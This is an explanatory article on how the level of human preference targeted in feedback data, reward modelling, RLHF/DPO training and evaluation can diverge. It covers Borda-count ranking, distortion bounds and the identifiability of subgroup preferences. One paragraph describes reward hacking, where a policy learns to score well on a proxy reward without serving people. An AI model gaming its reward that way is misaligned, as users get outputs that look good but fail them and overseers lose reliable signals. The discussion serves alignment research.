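# Mismatch between the level of human preference targeted in training data, optimisation and evaluation

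## What is a level of preference, and where can levels diverge?

An AI model's success can be defined by the preferences of one person, a group or a whole population, or by a standard meant to hold for everyone. Each of these is a level of preference. Developers choose a level when they collect human feedback, when they optimise a model on that feedback, and when they score the result, and these choices can differ. A level mismatch arises when they do differ and someone draws a conclusion about one level from evidence about another, without support for that inference.

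Suppose a company asks several thousand people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, merges the votes, and tunes its chatbot to produce the kind of answer that usually wins. Six in ten voters like direct answers and four in ten want careful caveats, a split used as an illustration in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026). The tuned chatbot gives direct answers. A user who shares the minority's taste then asks it about a medicine and finds the reply too blunt to trust, so the chatbot fails by this user's judgement even though it succeeds by the merged vote.

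*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put real people in roughly this position. The researchers tuned a small language model on the merged ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot answers and each rating is linked to its rater's profile. Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which: the one tuned on the merged ratings, one fitted to the participant's own earlier ratings, and two others. Each participant therefore gave an individual judgement of a model trained on everyone's ratings.

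### Individuals, groups, populations and shared standards

At the individual level, a response is good if the person who asked for it judges it good. At the group level, the preferences that count are those of people with something in common, such as a country, an age band, an online community or similar tastes. At the population level, they are those of everyone in a defined body of people, which may be the whole world or only the adults of one country. Developers intend shared standards, such as safety or honesty, to apply regardless of what a given user or group prefers, so counting preferences cannot show that a model meets them.

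Social scientists make finer distinctions. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) distinguish individual preferences, situational norms, cultural patterns and broader normative baselines. A situational norm is an expectation attached to a role and a setting, such as that a writer will disclose sources. It fits best at the group level, because a community upholds it through approval and disapproval, but it also varies with the occasion. The same patients may want a surgeon to be blunt in an emergency and tactful at the bedside. A cultural pattern belongs at the group level when a model serves several cultures and at the population level when it serves one. Dönmez and Falenska draw on accounts in which cultures mostly share the same values but weight them differently. They advise developers to treat cultural frameworks as hypotheses about individual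 users, never as rules. Their normative baseline corresponds to a shared standard. One version is the philosopher Bernard Gert's "common morality", which rules out serious harm, deception and coercion however much a model adapts to a place or a person.

### Whose judgement counts, and what to do with disagreement

A developer who has named a level must still decide how the model should behave when people at that level disagree. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat this as a separate question in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on models that reflect variation in human preferences. They distinguish three approaches, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The model can set out the range of positions that people actually support (Overton pluralism). It can faithfully follow one stated perspective, such as that of someone who prioritises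 access for people with limited mobility (steerable pluralism). Or it can represent each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it, for example 50, 30 and 20% (distributional pluralism).

The choice of whose judgements define success is separate from the choice of behaviour. Wu and Bodhwani list three possible references: an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup. At least in principle, any of the three behaviours can go with any of these references, so a developer who calls a model "pluralistic" has not specified a level.

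The references are connected by arithmetic. If groups $g$ divide a population without overlap, the population's share for an answer is the weighted average of the groups' shares:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $w_g$ the group's share of the population. The population average does not determine each group's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equally large groups, of which 80% and 20% choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. The case shows that such an error is possible, but not how often it happens.

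Wu and Bodhwani treat individuals as a related topic outside their scheme, because predicting one user's choices accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. Representing that disagreement also does not show that the system can predict a particular user's choices. The study of level mismatch has to include individuals, since claims about personalised products are made at that level.

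Many papers do not state the level. Dönmez and Falenska collected 281 papers on the social side of alignment, published between 2022 and August 2025, from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics. Annotators labelled each paper's alignment target from its title and abstract. The most common label was "underspecified", with 69 papers, followed by safety with 62. Some of the 69 may well name their target in the full text. Stronger evidence comes from a closer reading of all the papers on values, morals and culture and a selection of the rest, which found that they often left unclear which population mattered, why, and how far the claims applied beyond the data. Readers cannot check a paper for a level mismatch if it does not name a population.

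### The three stages at which a level is chosen

Most feedback consists of preference comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these picks as ground truth, because people make them under instructions, within a culture and often under time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. The levels of preference a developer can work with later depend on what is recorded. If the developer stores $(x, y^+, y^-, u)$, where $u$ identifies the annotator, the data can be used to study individual preferences, or group preferences if they also include relevant facts about $u$. Without $u$, only pooled preferences are available.

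Optimisation comes next. Write $r_u(x,y)$ for the personal reward, a number for how good user $u$ finds response $y$ to prompt $x$. Nobody observes this number directly. The Bradley–Terry model ties it to choices that people can observe:

$$P_u(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y) - r_u(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The formula also means that the probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the probability for A against C. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges may not follow this rule. Only score differences matter, so adding five points to all of one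 user's scores for a prompt changes no probability, and the scores of two users therefore have no common zero.

A reward model is trained to estimate these scores. Training adjusts it to make the picks in the data as probable as possible under the formula. The usual form has no input for $u$, so it estimates a single score $r(x,y)$ for everybody. Where people disagree, that score is some compromise among their personal rewards.

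Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this setting a policy, $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The last step looks for the policy that maximises

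$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy, with strength $\beta$, for differing from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out. It trains the policy on the pairs themselves, by minimising

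$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In words, training raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with both measured against the starting model.

At this stage, the level is visible in what the policy takes as input. A pooled policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives every user the same distribution of responses to a given prompt, while a user-conditioned policy $\pi(y \mid x, u)$ can vary that distribution by user. Kirk and colleagues trained both kinds on the same PRISM data, using the standard DPO loss for the pooled policy and a personalised version, P-DPO, for the user-conditioned one. P-DPO adds $u$ to the policy and takes a weighted mix of two losses, one for the actual user and one for a generic user. The generic-user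 loss gives the model a fallback for unknown users.

The usual score at the evaluation stage is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins against some fixed opponent $\pi_0$:

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in comparison data and how often each prompt and response occurs. Their proof takes the preference probability $P$ as given, but the developer determines $P$ by choosing who compares the responses. If a single user judges, $W$ becomes a per-user score $W_u$, whereas averaging everyone's comparisons makes it an aggregate score. In the opening example, the direct chatbot has an aggregate win rate of 60% against the cautious one, but if all the voters are consistent, each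 per-user score is either 100% or 0%.

### The main mismatches

Levels can diverge between any two stages, within the optimiser, or between the last stage and a claim based on it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) examines training methods that normalise rewards within a group of sampled responses (not people) and finds a structural limitation where reward distributions differ. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters who supply 971 comparisons and are split equally into three camps, favouring concise, detailed and technical answers. It uses the camp labels only for evaluation, so that any harm from merging the camps can be measured separately for each one.

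Some of the examples below are studies that cross levels deliberately, to measure what happens.

| Mismatch | Where the levels part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, individual claim | Optimisation and evaluation | A developer offers a model tuned to Gârbacea's 60% majority as the right model for every user |
| Conflicting groups, one reward | Data and optimisation | One reward model has to fit the concise, detailed and technical camps of *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* |
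| Personalised model, average score | Optimisation and evaluation | A developer reports a user-conditioned model only by its win rate over all users together |
| Group description, individual verdict | Data and evaluation | Kirk and colleagues prompt a model with a participant's age, gender and employment status, and the participant then judges the replies |
| Population match, subgroup claim | Evaluation and claim | The model in Wu and Bodhwani's example gets the total right and both groups wrong |
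| One population's rule, universal claim | Data and claim | Researchers carry safety criteria from one population to another without testing whether they fit, a habit that Dönmez and Falenska criticise |

### Two problems that look similar

An unrepresentative sample can leave the same users dissatisfied. Gârbacea points out that a few thousand annotators, mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, shape models that billions of people use. Better recruitment could fix this sampling problem, but it would not remove a level mismatch. If exactly 60% of all users like direct answers, a perfectly representative sample will show the 60/40 split, and a pooled chatbot that always gives direct answers will still fail the other 40%. A sample can also be badly skewed without any level mismatch, for example if a developer fits a separate model to each member of the sample and asks each member to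 judge their own.

Reward hacking can also be mistaken for a mismatch between levels. Lambert notes that the reward signal is at best a proxy for the true objective, so a policy under strong optimisation can learn to score well without giving people what they want. This can happen even when the training data, reward model and evaluation all target the same user's preferences. Fresh judgements can often distinguish the two problems. If the reward model's score rises while new votes from the same population become less favourable, the policy is exploiting the proxy. If those votes improve but a particular person's satisfaction drops, the levels have diverged.

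The two may also reinforce each other. Gârbacea argues that averaging over inconsistent judgements creates spurious patterns in the reward that a policy can exploit. This seems plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and settling it would take an experiment.

### Why a difference of levels is not yet an error

Some differences between levels are deliberate. A developer who tests a personalised model against a safety rule is right to move from the individual level to a shared standard. Some decisions also allow only one outcome for everybody, and Wu and Bodhwani grant that aggregating preferences is useful in those cases.

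Pooled data can also serve individuals well. When people want the same thing, their personal rewards nearly coincide, and pooling gives the model far more evidence than any one person could supply. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a pooled policy can infer from the prompt $x$ some of what it would otherwise need to know about $u$. Their results are consistent with this: participants preferred both tuned models to the generic model and to the one personalised by prompting, but the model fitted to their own ratings did only marginally better than the pooled one. These results come from one small model and one set of conversation topics, and may not carry over to others. They do support a conclusion about individuals, because the researchers asked the individuals themselves. A company that has only pooled votes lacks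 the evidence to draw one, even if its chatbot suits most of its users.

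## What does training on pooled preferences optimise?

When people disagree, a reward model fitted to their pooled votes represents a composite set of preferences that may not match any one person's. That composite depends on how the fitting procedure combines the votes.

### One set of scores for a divided population

Suppose every user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, each with personal rewards $r_u$. For a fixed prompt, a vote from a randomly chosen user favours $y$ over $y'$ with probability

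$$P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(r_u(y) - r_u(y'))\big]$$

A single reward model can only produce probabilities of the form $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$. Because $\sigma$ is nonlinear, averaging it over users' score gaps generally gives a different result from applying it to the average gap. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry models cannot be represented by a single Bradley–Terry model.

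For example, suppose half the users score A three points above B and are indifferent between B and C. The other half are indifferent between A and B and score B three points above C. In the pooled votes, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates imply that A beats C 88% of the time. The true figure is 95%, because every user scores A three points above C.

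The misfit can be much worse. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with three points between adjacent responses. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 64% of the votes. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Collecting more votes does not fix the error, because the formula is wrong for the population even though it is right for each person. The error disappears when there are only two responses, since one score gap can reproduce any split of votes. With three or more responses, the size of the error depends on how much users' score gaps vary, and the proof does not show how much they vary in real data.

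### Pooled training ranks by Borda count

Although the scores cannot fit everyone, the ranking they produce follows a known rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. With pairwise votes on $m$ responses, the equivalent is a response's average chance of beating another:

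$$B(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

The theorem is that the fitted score of $y$ exceeds that of $y'$ exactly when $B(y) > B(y')$. Training settles where no small change to any score improves the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when each response's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the votes. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual average win rates.

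Consider a population in which 55% rank A over B over C and 45% rank B over C over A, and everyone votes accordingly. If annotators see each pair equally often, the fitted model looks like this:

| Comparison | Share in the votes | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |

On average, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% and C wins 22.5%. B gets the top score, so a policy that simply maximises the score will answer B. Yet a majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. The model wrongly predicts that B would beat A with 63% of the vote.

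A developer who wants to avoid strong objections might deliberately choose B, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank A last. But most developers who fit a reward model do not think of themselves as choosing a voting rule, and Borda count has some awkward properties. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences. Here, A would win if its supporters falsely ranked B last.

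The outcome also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45. Shirali and colleagues show that with unlimited data, DPO, like reward modelling, orders responses by their average win rate against the rivals the developer sampled. In the example, if A and B appear equally often, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the sampled responses, even though the population's preferences haven't changed.

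To test whether such reversals could occur with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated rewards for the answer options. Changing how often each option was used as a comparison altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the top option by Borda count was only the second or third preference of each political group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average estimated reward. These results, calculated from survey answers under an assumed choice model, make reversals plausible but do not measure how often they occur in chatbots'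 reward models.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, uniformly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real reward model is a neural network that has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, and what it learns about one prompt affects its scores on others. In a synthetic test with a one-dimensional set of alternatives, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed Borda count closely. It remains uncertain how closely a large reward model follows Borda count on natural data.

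### Strength of preference drops out

Suppose 90% of users prefer response X to response Y by 0.5 points, and the other 10% prefer Y by 10 points. (Shirali and colleagues use a nearly identical case, in which the minority finds one response offensive.) The pooled share for X is

$$0.9\,\sigma(0.5) + 0.1\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.56$$

A reward model fitted to these votes scores X about 0.24 points above Y. The users' own score gaps average $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 10 = -0.55$, so Y has the higher mean utility.

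The strength of the minority's preference has almost no effect on the pooled share because each member can at most vote for Y every time. If the minority's gap were 4 points instead of 10, the pooled share for X would still be about 56%, but X would now have the higher mean utility. With a small adjustment to the majority's gap as well, the votes would be exactly the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when users always choose the response they value more, no algorithm can be sure of recovering the order of mean utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to users who choose probabilistically, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

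Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training does rank responses by mean utility if users' departures from the mean behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Ordinary inconsistency might meet this condition, but a small group's strong objection to one particular answer does not. Developers would most want to know how strongly users feel in disagreements of this second kind.

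The example shows that pooled training does not maximise mean utility, but it does not show that Y is the better answer, because mean utility may not be the right target. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-point gap means only that a user picks the same response nearly every time. Someone might always choose one date format over another and hardly care about it. To add up score gaps across people, a developer has to assume that consistency measures how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

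### Detecting disagreement in the scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of utilities for each response in place of one score. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and training maximises the probability of the observed votes under

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

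where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. A wide distribution marks a response on which the votes conflict.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. The researchers computed how much of the variation in utility the response itself explained. With the first version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined, so the model captured the conflict between the two criteria even without the labels.

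The spread also helped identify harmful responses. The researchers collected pairs of one safe and one harmful response to prompts designed to break a chatbot's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. When they used the second version and scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low percentile, because the same model's ordinary scores favoured the harmful response in 32.1% of pairs, more than the standard model's did.

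In this experiment the hidden context was an instruction to annotators, so the result may not carry over to differences between people. The method also treats one person's inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide distribution could reflect two groups with firm, opposing views or many people who are each inconsistent. It does not identify who holds which view, and whether pooled data can be separated by person afterwards is a harder problem.

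### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss of average utility can get. They borrow a measure from voting theory called distortion. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility that users receive from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_f$ for the policy that method $f$ learns from unlimited votes. The distortion of $f$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\max_{\pi} U(\pi)}{U(\pi_f)}$$

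The numerator of distortion is the average utility a developer could achieve with full knowledge of everyone's utilities. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users in the worst-case population get half the average utility that was achievable. If training must keep the policy near the starting model, the same limit applies to the benchmark policy used in the numerator.

Their model makes several assumptions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. A user picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ measures how reliably choices follow utility and is the same for everyone (they write it as $\beta$). Each user is an independent draw from the population. The analysis takes one prompt at a time and lets the policy put any probability on any response, so it leaves out generalisation between prompts. Many of the bounds use the quantity

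$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per user | At least $D(\kappa)$ | At least $D(\kappa)$ |
| Nash learning | Exactly $D(\kappa)$ | Exactly $D(\kappa)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(\kappa)^2$; at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\kappa$; no finite bound for some ways of sampling pairs |

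If users pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D(\kappa)$ about 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees at least 43% of the best achievable average utility. For RLHF with no limit on distance, the squared bound guarantees 18%.

Nash learning from human feedback does without scores. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons. With the 55/45 population above it would always answer A, and with the three camps that vote in a circle it would give each answer a third of the time. The proof of its bound relies on the fact that $\sigma$ is not far from a straight line when $\kappa$ is moderate. For any two policies,

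$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi')\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\kappa}$$

Here $\tfrac{1}{4}$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\kappa$. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with the utility-maximising policy, so the left side is at least zero. The utility-maximising policy's utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals $D(\kappa)$. The proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice, which is why its bound has a square.

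No method can do better with one vote per user, because some populations produce uninformative votes. Gölz and colleagues construct one in which a small minority gets utility 1 from a single special response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a little utility from every response except that one. They balance the groups so that votes split 50/50 on every pair of responses, even though the special response has the highest average utility.

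The exponential result for RLHF needs a different construction. Nearly all the votes on responses $a$ and $b$ come from comparisons with a third response, $c$, that the starting model almost never produces. The policy cannot move far enough from the starting model to produce $c$ often, so it must choose between $a$ and $b$ using scores that mostly reflect how each did against $c$. The construction requires the responses sampled for comparison to differ greatly from those the starting model would write. Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's distortion as an open problem when the two distributions match.

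Nash learning has a better guarantee than RLHF, but it does not recover preference intensity. In the 90/10 example, X wins 56% of the votes, so both methods pick X. The ratio of Y's average utility to X's depends on the utility levels as well as the gaps between them. With $\kappa = 10$, suppose the minority gets 0 from X and 1 from Y. If the majority gets 0.05 from X and 0 from Y, the ratio is 2.2. If the majority gets 1 from X and 0.95 from Y, the ratio is 1.06. The utility gaps and the votes are the same in both cases. Distortion is useful for comparing methods, but a developer therefore cannot calculate it from comparison data.

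All of these are worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees, with training limited to one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28, relative to the best single policy for that group. The paper's method, which can answer differently depending on a user's group memberships, reduced this to 1.08. The paper proves that this method asymptotically meets the bound $D(\kappa)$ for every named group at once, and that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy is allowed to serve. The coffee results suggest that typical losses may be far smaller than the worst case, although choosing among four coffees is very different from judging open-ended chatbot answers.

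The bounds also apply to evaluation. Gölz and colleagues note that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to votes from many users, so in the worst case a lower-ranked model could give users several times as much utility on average as the top-ranked one.

### An average that may suit nobody

A method that did maximise average utility could still disappoint every individual. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, give an argument of this kind. They assume that annotators agree on how each response scores on each quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and differ only in how much weight they give the qualities. Write $r_i$ for the score on quality $i$, $\lambda_i^h$ for annotator $h$'s weight on it and $p^h$ for the share of the data that $h$ labels. The pooled reward, up to a term that does not affect the choice of response, is

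$$\sum_h p^h \sum_i \lambda_i^h\, r_i(y) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_h p^h \lambda_i^h\Big) r_i(y)$$

Training then uses the annotators' average weights. If one annotator weights helpfulness and harmlessness 0.9 to 0.1, another weights them 0.1 to 0.9, and each labels half the data, training optimises for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the resulting model "could misalign with every labeler".

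This argument shows only that averaging annotators' weights can do harm. If one response is best on both qualities, both annotators want it and averaging does no harm. The proof also starts from a weighted sum of the annotators' true rewards, but fitting one reward model to their pooled votes need not produce that sum, as the 90/10 example shows. The argument is therefore better read as a limit on what averaging can achieve even when it works as intended. It includes no estimate of how much real annotators' weights differ.

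### Which aggregates comparisons can support

A developer who must serve everyone with one policy might prefer to combine rewards in some other way, such as maximising the utility of the worst-off user, but comparison data tightly restrict the options. A user's choices depend only on the differences between their scores, so adding a constant to all of one user's scores should not change the combined ranking. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations (weighted sums plus a constant) meet this requirement.

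The worst-off rule fails this requirement because adding a constant to one user's scores can change which response it selects. If two users score response $y$ at 2 and 5, and response $y'$ at 4 and 4, the lowest scores are 2 and 4, so the rule selects $y'$. Adding 5 to all of the first user's scores changes the pairs to 7 and 5 for $y$, and 9 and 4 for $y'$. The lowest scores are now 5 and 4, so the rule selects $y$, although neither user's preference between the responses has changed. The average is higher for $y'$ in both cases.

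Shirali and colleagues treat the equal-weight average as the natural choice but acknowledge that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The worst-off rule is still meaningful under their result, but a developer needs something beyond comparisons to apply it, such as a common zero point for different people's utilities.

Even the plain average requires information about annotators. With anonymous votes, it is impossible to learn in general. If the dataset records which pairs of votes came from the same person, a developer can estimate how much users' score gaps vary and improve on DPO's approximation:

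$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

$\Delta_u$ is user $u$'s score gap between two responses, and $\bar\Delta$ is the mean gap. Standard DPO in effect keeps only the first term. The correction is approximate, but it brings the policy closer to the one that maximises average reward.

The policy that maximises average reward can be recovered exactly if representatives of every user type vote on every pair. Suppose the types are equally common and each follows the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that they all pick $y$ rather than all picking $y'$ are the product of their separate odds, which depends only on the sum of their score gaps. A version of DPO trained only on the unanimous votes therefore converges on that policy, but it discards all votes on pairs where the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues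 prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly, as DPO's does, and converges on the right policy must also discard these votes. A developer can avoid discarding them by training one reward model per type, averaging the models' scores and using the averages to relabel the data, but this requires training and storing several models.

Shirali and colleagues tried the unanimity method on an 8-billion-parameter language model with three invented user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and training on unanimous votes raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The baseline figures show that pooled training can rank most pairs correctly even when its guarantees fail. The researchers knew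 the user types because they had invented them, but a developer working with real annotators would have to identify the types first. They suggest questionnaires as one way to do this.

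## Can pooled data be separated again by person or group?

Two populations with different preferences can produce the same pooled votes. Take one prompt with two responses, A and B. In an indifferent population, every vote is a coin toss. In a split population, half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B. If each person votes once and the developer keeps no identifiers, A gets about 50% of the votes in either population, and collecting more votes will not show which population they came from.

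A developer can distinguish the indifferent population from the split one by having each person vote a second time and linking the two votes. People in the indifferent population repeat their first choice half the time, whereas people in the split population always do. The test can work with very few people, because if ten indifferent people each vote twice, the chance that all ten repeat their first choice is below one in a thousand.

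A personalised model could give everyone in the split population the response they want, but would achieve nothing in the indifferent one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Single anonymous votes identify the share of votes for A, but not whether the population is split.

### What one anonymous vote per person leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which populations could produce a given vote share. Let a vote for A count as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let $m_u$ be the average of the votes that person $u$ would cast over many repetitions. Pooled votes give the mean, $\mu = \mathbb{E}_u[m_u]$. Persistent disagreement is the variance between people, $\tau = \mathrm{Var}_u(m_u)$, which is 0 in the indifferent population and 1 in the split one. Anonymous votes are consistent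 with any value of $\tau$ from 0 to $1-\mu^2$.

Suppose 60% of pooled votes favour direct answers over cautious ones, so that $\mu = 0.2$. Perhaps 60% of users always want direct answers, which makes $\tau$ 0.96. Or perhaps every user picks the direct answer 60% of the time, which makes $\tau$ zero. Linked repeats distinguish these cases through the identity

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

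where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the probability that votes from two different people disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the probability that two votes from one person disagree. Different people disagree 48% of the time in both cases. One person's two votes never disagree if users have firm views, and disagree 48% of the time if they waver.

The identity assumes that a person's two votes are related only through their stable taste. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it for consistency will seem to hold a firm view. A longer gap between votes reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that persistent disagreement between two annotators may reflect different interpretations of the task rather than different values.

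An abstain option can distinguish people whose preferences waver from people who have no preference and pick only because the interface requires it. Repeated votes cannot separate the two groups, because both can look like coin tosses. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formally models people with several competing priorities and finds that letting them report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. As of 2024, annotation guidelines typically excluded ties, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reported that no substantial preference dataset recorded them.

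### The claim about subgroups

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, aggregate pairwise data cannot determine both the subgroup composition of the population and what each subgroup prefers, however large the sample.

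The paper states this in terms of the posterior, the probabilities an analyst assigns to competing explanations after seeing the data. Any set of single anonymous votes is equally likely under the indifferent and split populations, so the votes cannot shift the odds between them. An analyst who initially thinks a split is twice as likely as indifference will still think so after a million votes.

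Two demonstrations support the claim, both using a Bradley–Terry model with two subgroups that have opposing preferences over five attributes. In one, the preferences conflicted strongly, and a single model fitted to the pooled votes gave almost no weight to any attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population but 0.06 to 0.07 within subgroups. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a subgroup. The other demonstration varied how much the subgroups differed, and the ratio of subgroup error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

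These results show that a model can fit pooled votes well and still make large errors about subgroups. They do not show that the subgroups are unrecoverable, because a model with one set of weights could not have represented two subgroups even with perfect data. Proving that subgroups are unrecoverable requires two different populations that produce the same votes on every pair.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, supply such a proof. In their model, each response has known features, such as relevance and style, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Suppose half the users have weights $\beta$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-\beta$. If $d$ is the difference in features between two responses, the pooled share for one of them is

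$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\beta^\top d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-\beta^\top d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every pair splits 50/50 whatever $\beta$ is, so single anonymous votes cannot reveal what the two camps disagree about, or how strongly.

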